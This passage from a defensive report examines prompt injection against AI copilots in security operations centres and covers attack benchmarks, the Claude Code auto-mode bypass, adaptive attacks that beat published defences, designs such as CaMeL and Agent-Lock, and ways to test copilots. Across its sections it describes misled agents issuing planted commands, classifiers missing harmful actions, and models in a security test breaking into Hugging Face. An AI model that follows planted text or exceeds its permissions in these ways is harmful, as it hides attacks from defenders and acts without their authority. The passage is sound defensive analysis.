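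OpenAI automates part of this with GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6 and keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same approach on a larger scale. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate by about 94%. Resistance to users who tried to override the developer's instructions reached 99.99%.

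These are large improvements, but OpenAI used GPT-Red for both the training and the tests, so the scores may partly reflect training against the same attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content, which is how log entries reach a copilot, than directly through chat.

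Anthropic's published results show how much the number of attack attempts and the setting can change a score. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison of several companies' models on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports the older results for Claude Opus 4.6, where the attacker targeted a model operating a graphical interface.

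| Model | Test | Attack success, first attempt | Attack success, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |

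The same Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Its successor, Opus 4.8, did well on the Gray Swan benchmark, but VentureBeat reports that it failed on 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks when the attacker adapted to it. Extra safeguards reduced that to 2.09%. A single percentage for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task, the attacker and the number of tries.

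None of these tests used logs from a SOC, and they mostly measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source rather than whether it accepts a false explanation. Gemini 4, for instance, resisted planted instructions in Canale's tests but accepted a few cover stories.

### A perfect score, then a successful attack

In August 2026, a dispute over Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, showed how a defence can score perfectly on a careful test and fail soon afterwards. Claude Code's "auto mode" runs most actions without asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that one part scans data returned by tools and adds a warning to the model's context window if it finds a likely injection. Another checks each proposed action and blocks those that look harmful or don't fit the user's request.

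Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each repeated ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex.

The test provides little evidence of how much auto mode itself contributed. With its protections off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The 720 attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios, and zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% on similar ones.

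On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. It began with a request to summarise a web page and, after a series of steps that each looked reasonable, ended with the attacker's program running on the user's computer. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack's three versions succeeded in three, three and four of five runs each. Willison (2026) adds in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

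Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that auto mode was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes his paraphrase of the reply, which described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and "not a security guarantee". Anthropic had also said in its announcement of auto mode that the feature does not eliminate risk, and had recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

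A reader of Willison's blog post objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed an instruction from the website. Willison agreed and described it as an attack through a confusing environment. On that reading, the 0.00% score is consistent with Rehberger's result, because the benchmark measured something narrower than whether an attacker could take control. The distinction does little to protect a SOC, because attackers also partly control a copilot's environment and can mislead it with false explanations that contain no instructions.

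In July, Khlaaf and Milanov of the AI Now Institute showed that Claude Code and Codex could run malicious code when asked to do a security review of an outside codebase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The demonstration worked on several models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### Why fixed tests make defences look better

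Fixed tests use attacks written before the defence existed or without knowledge of how it works, so they don't show how well it resists a real attacker, who can study it and change whatever fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

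Auto mode shows a milder version of the same effect. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, spent two weeks looking for harmful actions that auto mode's classifier would allow. The classifier missed 12% of the harmful actions it was tested on, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These figures are not directly comparable with Trajectory Labs' zero because the attacks tested only the classifier. They do show that an attacker could find gaps in the classifier by looking for them.

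An attacker outside a SOC has fewer advantages than these researchers had, but can still practise on a similar model and send more log entries with little effort. A low success rate per attempt therefore doesn't guarantee a low overall risk. If each planted text had an independent 0.2% chance of working, at least one of 500 would work about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once against a model will probably fail again, so the true figure may be much lower.

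### Can anyone remove prompt injection completely?

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that nobody should expect a complete fix for prompt injection comparable to parameterised queries, because a language model has no equivalent way to separate commands from data. Marking, classifiers and training can make a harmful response less likely, but they can't rule it out. David C therefore advises organisations to reduce the risk and limit the damage. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

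The best reply is that this is true of the model but not of the whole system. Pasquini and colleagues agree that prompt injection remains an open problem in general, but they argue that a complete defence is possible in narrow settings where the data has a known structure and the agent doesn't need users' words. AIOpsShield resembles a parameterised query because ordinary software does the separation, so the attacker's text never reaches the model. If the templates cover every field, the attacker can't get past it by rewording the text.

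For a SOC, the reply works only for alerts that a copilot can judge without reading text written by outsiders. David C's argument still applies to the rest, including most phishing and web attacks. For those, what matters in practice is how low the failure rate can go, and newer models have greatly reduced it for planted instructions.

A SOC can also treat a failed injection as evidence of an attack, an advantage that most users of AI agents lack. An attacker who sends hundreds of planted texts in the hope that one works gives the defenders hundreds of chances to notice. To benefit, the SOC has to raise an alert whenever a copilot or classifier recognises an injection, instead of discarding the text.

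## If the copilot is misled anyway, what limits the damage?

A SOC has to assume that some planted text will get past its filters and mislead the model. The harm then depends on controls outside the model, which can block a bad action, limit how often it happens or undo it. These controls can work very well against harmful actions, but they help much less when the copilot dismisses a real attack.

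### Permissions and separate accounts

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task requires. An agent that investigates web alerts needs to search the SIEM and look up addresses, but it doesn't need to delete mailboxes or edit firewall rules. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the company Dariel, told IT-Online that an agent will probably follow a written instruction not to disable privileged accounts without approval. If the rule matters, he argues, the agent should be unable to disable those accounts until someone approves.

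A permitted tool can also do more than its owner intended. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "find", a standard file-search command that can also run programs on the files it finds. The paper recommends replacing it with a tool that only searches. Similarly, a SOC could give an agent a function that returns the log lines for one address and time window, instead of full command-line access.

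A SOC can also separate reading logs from taking action. One agent reads the logs and has no tools that change anything, while a separate program with its own account carries out actions and never receives the log text. In Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration, one agent could both read the firewall log and change the DNS settings. The separation works only if very little passes from the agent to the program. If the agent can send a paragraph explaining why an action is necessary, that paragraph can include the attacker's false claim.

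### Typed requests, quotas and rollback

A typed action request is a form with fixed fields. Addington requires one for every action in Agent-Lock, a program that sits between a SOC agent and the tools it controls. The model must give the type of action, the target, the risk level, a way to undo the action, and the evidence for it, including the source of each piece. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, checks these fields against its rules. For example, it can look up the target in the company's list of computers, which would be hard to do reliably if the request were written as an English sentence.

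A request with valid fields can still be wrong, such as one to isolate a healthy payment server. Quotas limit how much damage a series of such requests can do. Agent-Lock caps the number of disruptive actions for each computer or account over a given period. It also calls in a person if the agent attempts more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. If a SOC allowed three isolations an hour, an attacker who misled the agent could disconnect three computers in that hour instead of three hundred. However, the attacker might use up the quota with decoys before starting the real intrusion.

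Slankamenac suggests matching an agent's authority to the consequences of each action. An agent might isolate one laptop with little or no approval, because someone can easily reconnect it. It should have less freedom when an action is harder to reverse or affects more systems. He thinks a company's leaders might accept that one or two percent of automatic actions will be mistakes that staff have to reverse by hand.

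Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects. Reconnecting a payment server won't recover the lost sales, and nobody can recall data that an agent has sent to an attacker.

Restoring the agent itself can also be difficult. Shah and Kathrotia point out that deleting the bad steps from a conversation doesn't undo file changes or remove saved memories. They cite an audit of models whose servers had kept internal data from a cancelled run. That data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the cancelled text was no longer in the model's input. A SOC that catches a misled agent should therefore reverse its last action, start a new session and check the agent's memory.

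### Six designs applied to the web-shop alert

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Google, IBM, ETH Zurich and elsewhere start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to meet this standard, but that agents for narrower tasks can, and they describe six design patterns for building them.

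None of their ten case studies is about a SOC. The table applies the patterns to the web-shop alert, assuming the prober's search terms include the false claim about an approved security test.

| Pattern | How it would handle the alert | What the false claim could still do | What the SOC would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns the analyst's question into a prewritten search, and software shows the results only to the analyst | Mislead the analyst directly | Summaries, verdicts and follow-up searches |
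| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of steps before reading any logs | Corrupt the summary, or the values used in a planned step | The ability to follow an unexpected lead |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call labels each request as SQL or not, and software counts the labels | Change the label of any request that contains it | Judgments that depend on several requests together, unless software can make them |
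| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without reading the logs, and another reads the logs without any tools | Corrupt whatever the reading model returns | Plans that respond to details in the logs |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that fetches the logs, has another model read them and uses the result | Corrupt the values the program uses | Flexibility when the logs contain something the program didn't anticipate |
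| Context-minimisation | Software removes the analyst's question before the model writes its answer | Everything it could do before, since it arrives in the logs | Answers that fit the question closely |

Plan-then-execute would suit many routine alerts. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built, for example, follows a predictable route from an outside address to an internal machine and its owner. A plan can fix that order and leave blanks for the values. The pattern suits open-ended investigations less well. In the workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues tested, the model could request another round of searches after reading the first results.

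Map-reduce keeps text in one request from affecting how the model judges another. This helps less here because the prober wrote all forty requests and could put the false claim in each.

In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' résumé-screening example, a malicious résumé can still improve its own ranking but can't lower anyone else's. They accept this because a candidate could get the same benefit by submitting an especially good-looking résumé. A SOC is different because an attacker usually cares only about the verdict on their own activity, so a design that confines the damage to that verdict still gives them what they want.

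### CaMeL can protect the target but not the verdict

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, puts the code-then-execute pattern into practice. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
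3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose an analyst asks a copilot built this way to investigate the web-shop alert and block the sender if the attack is real. The plan fetches the forty requests, uses the quarantined model to judge whether they are malicious, and blocks the sender if they are judged to be. The plan can take the address from the field the web server filled in, and a policy can deny a block on any address that came from the quarantined model. Planted text naming the shop's payment provider would then not change which address the firewall blocks, and it could not add a step that opens the firewall.

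The decision to block still depends on the quarantined model's answer. If that model treats the claim about an approved test as true, the plan runs as written and blocks nothing.

A misleading summary can also reach the analyst. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that CaMeL checks the values that go into tools but not what the agent finally tells the user. A planted instruction could therefore appear in a summary, and the analyst could carry it out. They suggest scanning the output for such instructions, but this would probably miss many false explanations, as guardrail classifiers do.

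CaMeL also has drawbacks. Tallam and Miller estimate that a task in which the quarantined model reads ten emails could take more than ten seconds, which would matter in a live chat but less in automated triage. The policies are probably a bigger burden for a SOC, because someone has to write and maintain one for each tool. Tallam and Miller also cite a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of general office tasks, though newer versions may do better. They work for a security company, and the evidence for the improvements they propose comes from internal tests.

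CaMeL checks its policies only when the plan reaches a tool call. If a plan to isolate a computer lacks a required approval, the agent may finish a long investigation before CaMeL rejects the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to find such problems before the plan starts. It converts the plan into a diagram of its possible states, and a program called a model checker tests every path against rules such as this one:

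*Always(isolated(host) ⇒ IR_approval(host, isolation))*

Whenever the plan has isolated a computer, the incident response (IR) team must have approved the isolation. If a path through the plan breaks this rule, the checker returns that path so that the model can correct the plan. CaMeLoT can also require every ticket to be eventually resolved or escalated, which would stop an agent from abandoning an alert. But a plan that resolves a real attack as a false alarm also satisfies that rule.

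### How Agent-Lock limits a SOC agent

Agent-Lock was designed specifically for SOCs. It checks the agent's input, each proposed action and each sequence of actions in three stages, which Addington numbers from zero:

- **Stage 0** removes or neutralises text in untrusted fields that looks like an instruction, and labels each field with its source.
- **Stage 1** checks that the action request is valid and that sufficiently trusted evidence supports any high-impact action. It also consults the company's records of computers, accounts and approved maintenance.
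- **Stage 2** applies the quotas and blocks any sequence of actions that would cut the SOC off from its monitoring or login systems.

The policy engine then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person. Its firmest rule protects "Tier-0" systems, which the rest of the organisation depends on, such as a domain controller that checks logins across a Windows network. Agent-Lock always blocks disruptive actions against these systems, including isolating them, shutting them down, revoking accounts and changing access rules.

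Addington proves that an attacker can't get around this rule by changing a log record. The proof assumes that the register of computers labels every Tier-0 system correctly, and that no tool does anything Agent-Lock doesn't account for. It also assumes that the attacker can manipulate at most one log record per decision and can't change the register or Agent-Lock.

The planted text may change what the model requests, but it can't change whether the policy engine treats the target as Tier-0, because the engine decides that from the register alone. The limit of one log record therefore seems unnecessary for this result, since the rule would hold even if the attacker had written every record the model read.

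To test Agent-Lock, Addington built 50 synthetic cases from Bot-IoT, a public dataset of network traffic, and ran each case five times. Twenty were clear threats, and 15 were unusual but harmless. The other 15 were adversarial. Ten of these contained prompt injections, and five contained forged logs that implicated the company's own systems. In the table, a violation means that the agent took a destructive or incorrect action.

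| Measure | GPT-4 agent alone | Only checking the form of requests | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations in harmless cases | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations in adversarial cases | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock also blocked 6% of valid actions. Checking only the form of a request barely helped, presumably because a misled model can still produce a well-formed request. Checking the source of the evidence seems to have made most of the difference. When Addington turned that check off, eight of the ten injections succeeded, compared with none when it was on.

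Eight out of ten is hard to reconcile with the 22% violation rate for an agent with no protection. The eight may be cases that failed in at least one of the five runs. If each run had an independent 22% chance of failure, about 71% of cases would fail at least once.

These results are promising but weak evidence. Zero violations in 15 adversarial cases is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 18% on similar cases. The experiment also measured only Stage 1, so the quotas and the checks on sequences of actions remain untested.

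### What the Agent-Lock proof leaves out

The proof depends on the register being correct. If someone has labelled a domain controller as an ordinary server, the Tier-0 rule doesn't protect it. Agent-Lock reduces this risk by treating any computer missing from the register as Tier-0. But an intruder's own laptop would probably be missing too, so the agent couldn't isolate it. The rule also prevents the agent from containing a domain controller that an attacker has taken over. A SOC would need staff who could respond to both cases quickly.

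Systems not classed as Tier-0 don't have the same guarantee. A company's web shop may be important but fall outside that class, and its payment provider's address doesn't belong to one of the company's own computers. For these targets, Agent-Lock relies on quotas and its check of the evidence.

The evidence check in the sample code looks up how far to trust a source, but it takes the source's name from the model's request, so a misled model could attribute a visitor's claim to the endpoint software. The policy engine should instead retrieve the log record that the request cites and determine the source itself.

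Agent-Lock also adjusts its trust in each source over time, using this formula:

*new trust = (1 − η) × old trust + η × outcome*

The outcome is 1 if the evidence led to a good result and 0 if it didn't, and η controls how quickly trust changes. With η at 0.1, a source whose trust starts at 0.5 would pass a threshold of 0.8 after nine good outcomes in a row. An attacker might therefore send obvious attacks that the agent handles correctly, then use the same source to mislead it. Addington proves that these adjustments can't weaken the Tier-0 rule, but the proof doesn't rule out this kind of preparation against other systems.

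The proof covers only the actions that Agent-Lock carries out. If planted text leads the agent to classify a real attack as harmless, the agent might request no action, and Agent-Lock would have nothing to block. The test of adversarial cases has the same gap because it counted destructive or incorrect actions, so an agent that wrongly did nothing could still have scored 0%.

### Closing an alert needs no dangerous permission

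A SOC can remove a triage agent's permission to change the firewall and still find the agent useful, but it can't remove the agent's influence over which alerts people investigate, because that is the purpose of triage. Microsoft's triage agent can resolve alerts as false alarms, and even a copilot that only writes summaries can lead an analyst to close an alert.

To cause a harmful action, an attacker has to mislead the model and also get past permissions, quotas and perhaps an approval step, but misleading the model may be enough to hide an attack. Anyone can reopen a closed alert, but nobody will do so unless they suspect a mistake.

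Limiting the copilot's actions can make missed attacks more likely if designers treat doing nothing as the safe choice. Blocking an uncertain containment action is often sensible, but the alert should then go to a person and stay open. The SOC also needs separate controls on dismissing alerts.

One such control is detection rules that the model can't override. For the web shop, a rule could alert an analyst whenever a request containing SQL receives an unusually large response from the database. The copilot could add an explanation but couldn't close the alert. These rules should rely on facts that an outsider can't simply write into a field, such as the size of a response or a successful login after many failures. They will raise some false alarms and can only detect attacks that someone anticipated, so a SOC would probably reserve them for the most serious patterns.

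The SOC can also require evidence before the copilot dismisses an alert. Under AIDA's rule, an empty search doesn't count as evidence that the activity was harmless. A stricter rule would also consider who could have written the evidence. The claim about an approved security test came from the shop's search box, so the software would look for a matching entry in the company's own record of approved work. If it found none, the alert would stay open. Agent-Lock already consults such records before it allows an action, and a SOC could apply the same check to dismissals.

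This should work well against false claims of authority. It would be less effective if the planted text made the copilot omit an important event, because the remaining evidence might be accurate and come from trusted sources.

A copilot's high confidence score is not a good substitute for evidence that an alert can be closed. *LLMs in the Security Operations Center* (tianpan.co, 2026), a personal blog post, warns against automatically closing every alert above a single confidence cutoff. The risk is greater when an attacker wrote some of the telemetry, because text that changes the model's verdict may also raise its confidence.

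### How often would random checks find a missed attack?

Analysts can also limit the damage by re-examining a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day and analysts re-examine 20 of them, or 2%. If an attacker gets one real alert closed, the analysts have a 2% chance of picking it. If the same trick causes 50 wrong closures, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

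Random checks are therefore better at measuring an agent's error rate and finding repeated attacks than at stopping a single intrusion. A SOC could improve its odds of catching a single intrusion by checking more of the alerts that the agent closed because of text an outsider could have written. If 100 of the 1,000 closures were in that group and analysts took all 20 checks from it, a wrongly closed alert in the group would have a 20% chance of being checked. The SOC should still check a few of the rest at random, since software may sometimes misidentify where evidence came from.

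Ordinary software should choose the sample, so that a misled agent can't influence the choice. Analysts should also reach their own verdict before seeing the agent's. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts missed far more attacks when they were shown the agent's verdict and it had wrongly cleared the email.

### How much does human approval help?

Asking a person to approve each important action can stop harm that no policy anticipated. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading requests they find annoying. Tallam and Miller call the habit of approving warnings without reading them "prompt fatigue". They propose no confirmation for low-risk read actions, light confirmation for changes within the user's own environment, and stronger approval for actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders.

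An approval should also apply to one specific action. If an analyst approves isolating one laptop, the agent shouldn't be able to reuse that approval to isolate another. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording each approval with an identifier and the number of times the agent has used it. They cite a study which found that agent logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. These gaps would make it hard to establish whether somebody had approved an action before it happened.

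The best available evidence on how analysts use an LLM in daily work suggests that they prefer to make decisions themselves. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the questions were about understanding or writing commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text. Only about 4% were requests for a judgment, such as whether something was malicious.

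*AI cybersecurity study*, an account by CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the analysts were protected from relying too heavily on GPT-4. Its explanations often pointed out suspicious behaviour or described the risk, so they could influence an analyst's verdict even when the analyst hadn't asked for one. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were accurate or whether the analysts' decisions improved.

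The setting was also very different from automated triage. The analysts were volunteers from a single company, and one of them asked about 600 of the questions. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems, so analysts had to paste in whatever they wanted it to explain. Company policy barred them from submitting confidential data, which may have discouraged them from asking about whole incidents.

One advantage of pasting in the text was that the analyst always had the original command to compare with the explanation. One analyst stopped using the tool after two wrong answers in a row, which suggests that at least some errors were noticeable. A triage agent, by contrast, selects the evidence itself and may show the analyst only the conclusion.

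Bono's trial is more direct evidence of over-reliance, because the analysts could read each email themselves. The size of the effect may differ in other SOCs, but an attacker's false explanation could be even more persuasive than an ordinary mistake.

Singh and colleagues describe research on delaying the AI's answer to give people time to form their own view. The delay can reduce over-reliance, but it can also lead people to ignore good advice. Because it slows the work, a SOC might use it only for important cases.

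### When can a reviewer notice the mistake?

A reviewer can catch an error only if the screen shows something that conflicts with it. The table shows how this applies to a copilot's verdict on an alert.

| What the reviewer sees | Errors they could notice | Errors they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the summary | Claims that contradict something they already know | Wrong addresses, missing events, invented approvals |
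| The summary and the raw records | Wrong addresses, times and counts | False claims that also appear in the records |
| Raw records with the source of each value marked | A claim of approval that a visitor typed | Events in records that the copilot never retrieved |

The raw records would have been enough to expose the false addresses in LevelBlue's summaries. For the web-shop alert, the screen would also need to show that the claim about an approved test came from the search box and that the company has no record of such a test.

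For a containment request, software should show the target's name, its owner and what would stop working. It should take these details from the SIEM and the company's records, since a misled model could describe them wrongly. For an email, it should also reveal text that the sender has hidden from human readers.

Even with a well-designed screen, an analyst who has only a couple of minutes per alert will often have to rely on the summary. A SOC that wants meaningful approval should therefore ask for it rarely enough that analysts have time to open the records each time.

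## How can a security team test a copilot before trusting it?

A SOC has to know how often its own copilot makes mistakes before it can decide which actions need approval. Published error rates come from other models, logs and tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) therefore advises organisations to test AI security tools in their own environment before production use, using tests that include noisy data, missing information and malicious activity.

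A customer can't assume the maker will fix these weaknesses. When Shah reported that Google's Model Armor had missed all his planted log texts, Google replied that its bug bounty programme didn't cover guardrail bypasses in its AI products, however serious.

A security team can test a copilot most safely in a copy of the SOC's pipeline. The copy should have the same parsers, detection rules, instructions and model as the real one, but its tools should record each proposed action without carrying it out.

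### Which text reaches the model?

The tester starts with a list of the fields that outsiders can write to, and puts a different harmless marker in each, like AIOpsShield's canaries. The tester delivers each marker as an outsider would, by searching the web shop, trying a login or sending an email. Entering the markers directly in the SIEM would skip the web server and the parser, either of which might remove or shorten them.

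The tester then searches for each marker in the original log, the SIEM, the alert and the model's context window. Numbering the parts of a long marker shows where a system cut it off. Seymour worked in much the same order on a production SIEM.

The context window is often the hardest place to inspect because a product may show only its answer. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors to show how a customer could reconstruct the AI's inputs, decisions and outputs after an incident. If a vendor can't do this, the tester can ask the copilot to quote the field. A correct quote proves that the marker reached the context window, but a missing quote is only weak evidence that it didn't.

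A marker may arrive in one run but not another, because the copilot's searches depend on the alert and the number of logs, so the tester should repeat this step with small and large investigations. The tester should also search saved summaries, tickets and the agent's memory for the marker a few days later.

### Why run every alert twice?

Copilots also dismiss real attacks that contain no planted text, so the tester has to run each alert with and without the planted text and keep everything else the same, including the model version and the search results. This table shows hypothetical results for 100 real attacks.

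| | Left open with planted text | Closed with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Left open without it | 82 | 8 |
| Closed without it | 2 | 8 |

The copilot closed 10 attacks without the text and 16 with it, but the tester would need more alerts before drawing a conclusion. Only ten verdicts changed, eight in the attacker's favour and two against. If the text had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

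A version with neutral text of the same length is also useful, since a forty-word username might look suspicious whatever it says.

The test needs harmless alerts as controls, because a copilot that calls every alert malicious would never be tricked into missing an attack. With these controls, the team can also check whether an agent acts on any command it finds in a log, as Llama did in Shah's control trials. Some controls should contain true explanations, such as maintenance that the company's own records confirm. Otherwise a copilot could score well by ignoring good evidence.

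### Texts that fit the alert

A test that uses only crude orders will probably make a copilot look safer than it is, because text resembling ordinary work worked better in Barnes's simulator and other experiments. For the web shop, a suitable test text would claim that someone had approved the requests.

The surrounding records should also look real. While developing the simulator, Barnes noticed that models were less likely to take containment action when the records lacked realistic sources and trust labels. An unrealistic test could therefore make an agent look more restrained than it would be in use.

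A SOC should test a copilot with the exact instructions it will use, because they can make the model more or less likely to issue an attacker's command. Shah also tested the models with instructions to carry out any fix they identified. For the texts meant to run an attacker's program, GPT-4o issued the planted command in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22 with the ordinary instructions, but Llama's count fell from 29 to 19.

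The Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies also warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that existing security evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly represent real conditions. A tester should write several versions of each text and keep some hidden from whoever configures the copilot. Someone should also spend a fixed amount of time revising the texts that failed, as a determined attacker would.

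### Verdicts, summaries and actions need separate scores

Each kind of output can fail in a different way, so the tester should decide in advance what counts as a failure.

| Output | What to check | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The label and severity with and without the text | Any change in the attacker's favour, including from "malicious" to "suspicious" |
| Summary | A list of facts taken from the raw records | A wrong, missing or invented fact |
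| Action | The tool, the target and the values the agent sent | A harmful action, or no action where the clean run took a correct one |

People who grade summaries shouldn't know which ones came from runs with planted text. The tester should also count runs that produced no usable answer.

Barnes's results show how a combined score can mislead. The scoring gave one point for each correct containment action but subtracted only half a point for each wrong one, up to a cap. GPT-5.2, which took wrong containment actions in the most episodes, scored higher (3.07) than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.37), which took them in the fewest. Barnes warns that the total is not enough to decide whether to deploy a model.

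### How much does a clean result prove?

In LogJack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued none of the planted commands in 160 trials. This doesn't mean that its true failure rate is zero. If each trial has the same independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of no failures in 160 trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁶⁰. The upper end of the 95% interval that Shah reports is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

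*(1 − p)¹⁶⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 2.3%*

A system with no failures in 160 trials could therefore still fail as often as once in about 44 attempts. To bring the upper limit down to 0.5%, a SOC would need about 740 trials without a failure, or about 3,700 to reach 0.1%.

For an attacker who makes *n* independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Independent tries | True rate 2% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
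|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% | 18% |

But neither the tester's trials nor the attacker's tries are likely to be fully independent. Shah's 160 trials were five repeats of each of 32 texts. If a model always responded the same way to the same text, only 32 results would be independent, and the upper limit would rise to about 11%. The true upper limit is probably somewhere between 2.3% and 11%. A tester with a limited budget will usually learn more from new texts than from repeats of old ones.

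Dependence between attempts can also lower the attacker's chance of success. A 2% failure rate might mean that one text in fifty always works and the rest never do. An attacker who sent one text 200 times would then have only a 2% chance of success, while one who sent 200 different texts would have about a 98% chance. The SOC can't count on an attacker repeating the same text, so it should treat the table as a cautious estimate.

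Each try also leaves text in the logs. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of misleading the copilot and a separate 10% chance of alerting an analyst, who then blocks the attacker. The attacker would succeed before an analyst noticed only about 15% of the time, even with unlimited tries. Fairly weak detection can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but only if someone acts on the alert.

### Deciding what the copilot may do alone

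The same test result can justify autonomy for one action but not for another, depending on what a mistake costs. Suppose a SOC's test found no wrong isolations in 160 independent trials, and attackers plant 1,000 different texts a year. If the error rate were at its upper limit of 2.3%, the agent would isolate the wrong computer about 23 times a year. If it can isolate only laptops, at $500 per mistake, the yearly loss would be about $11,500, which the savings from using the agent might cover. The loss would be $4.6 million if it can isolate payment servers and each mistake costs $200,000.

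Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The Directorate's advice on cyber defence would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Few SOCs could run enough trials to justify removing human approval for irreversible actions where an error would do severe damage.

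When an alert could involve a serious intrusion, a SOC should treat closing it as hard to reverse, because a mistake may go unnoticed. The Directorate's example of AI in a SOC describes an organisation that gradually gains confidence in a platform's ability to suppress false positives, but it leaves out the case of an attacker who makes an intrusion look like a false positive.

A new copilot could first work alongside analysts, with no authority to act, so the SOC can compare their verdicts. The SOC could then allow one type of action at a time. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. It gave this advice in July 2026, after OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The joint guidance adds that organisations should reduce autonomy again after failures.

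### When to test again

A result applies only to the pipeline the SOC tested. How much of the test to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | All the paired runs |
| New data source or parser | The markers for that source, then paired runs on its alerts |
| New tool or wider permissions | Paired runs that could lead to the new actions |
| New instructions or saved "lessons" | Paired runs on the affected types of alert |

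The maker of a hosted model may update it on its own schedule, so the SOC should ask for notice of updates and also run a small test regularly. If the failure rate rose to 5%, a weekly test with 50 different texts would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one failure. At 1%, the chance would be only about 40%, so the weekly test can't replace the full one.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing how work continues when an AI tool fails or an attacker compromises it. A SOC could switch its copilot off for a shift and measure how many urgent alerts its analysts still handle in time. If they can't keep up, the SOC may be reluctant to switch the copilot off during a real attack.

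### What to record while the copilot is in use

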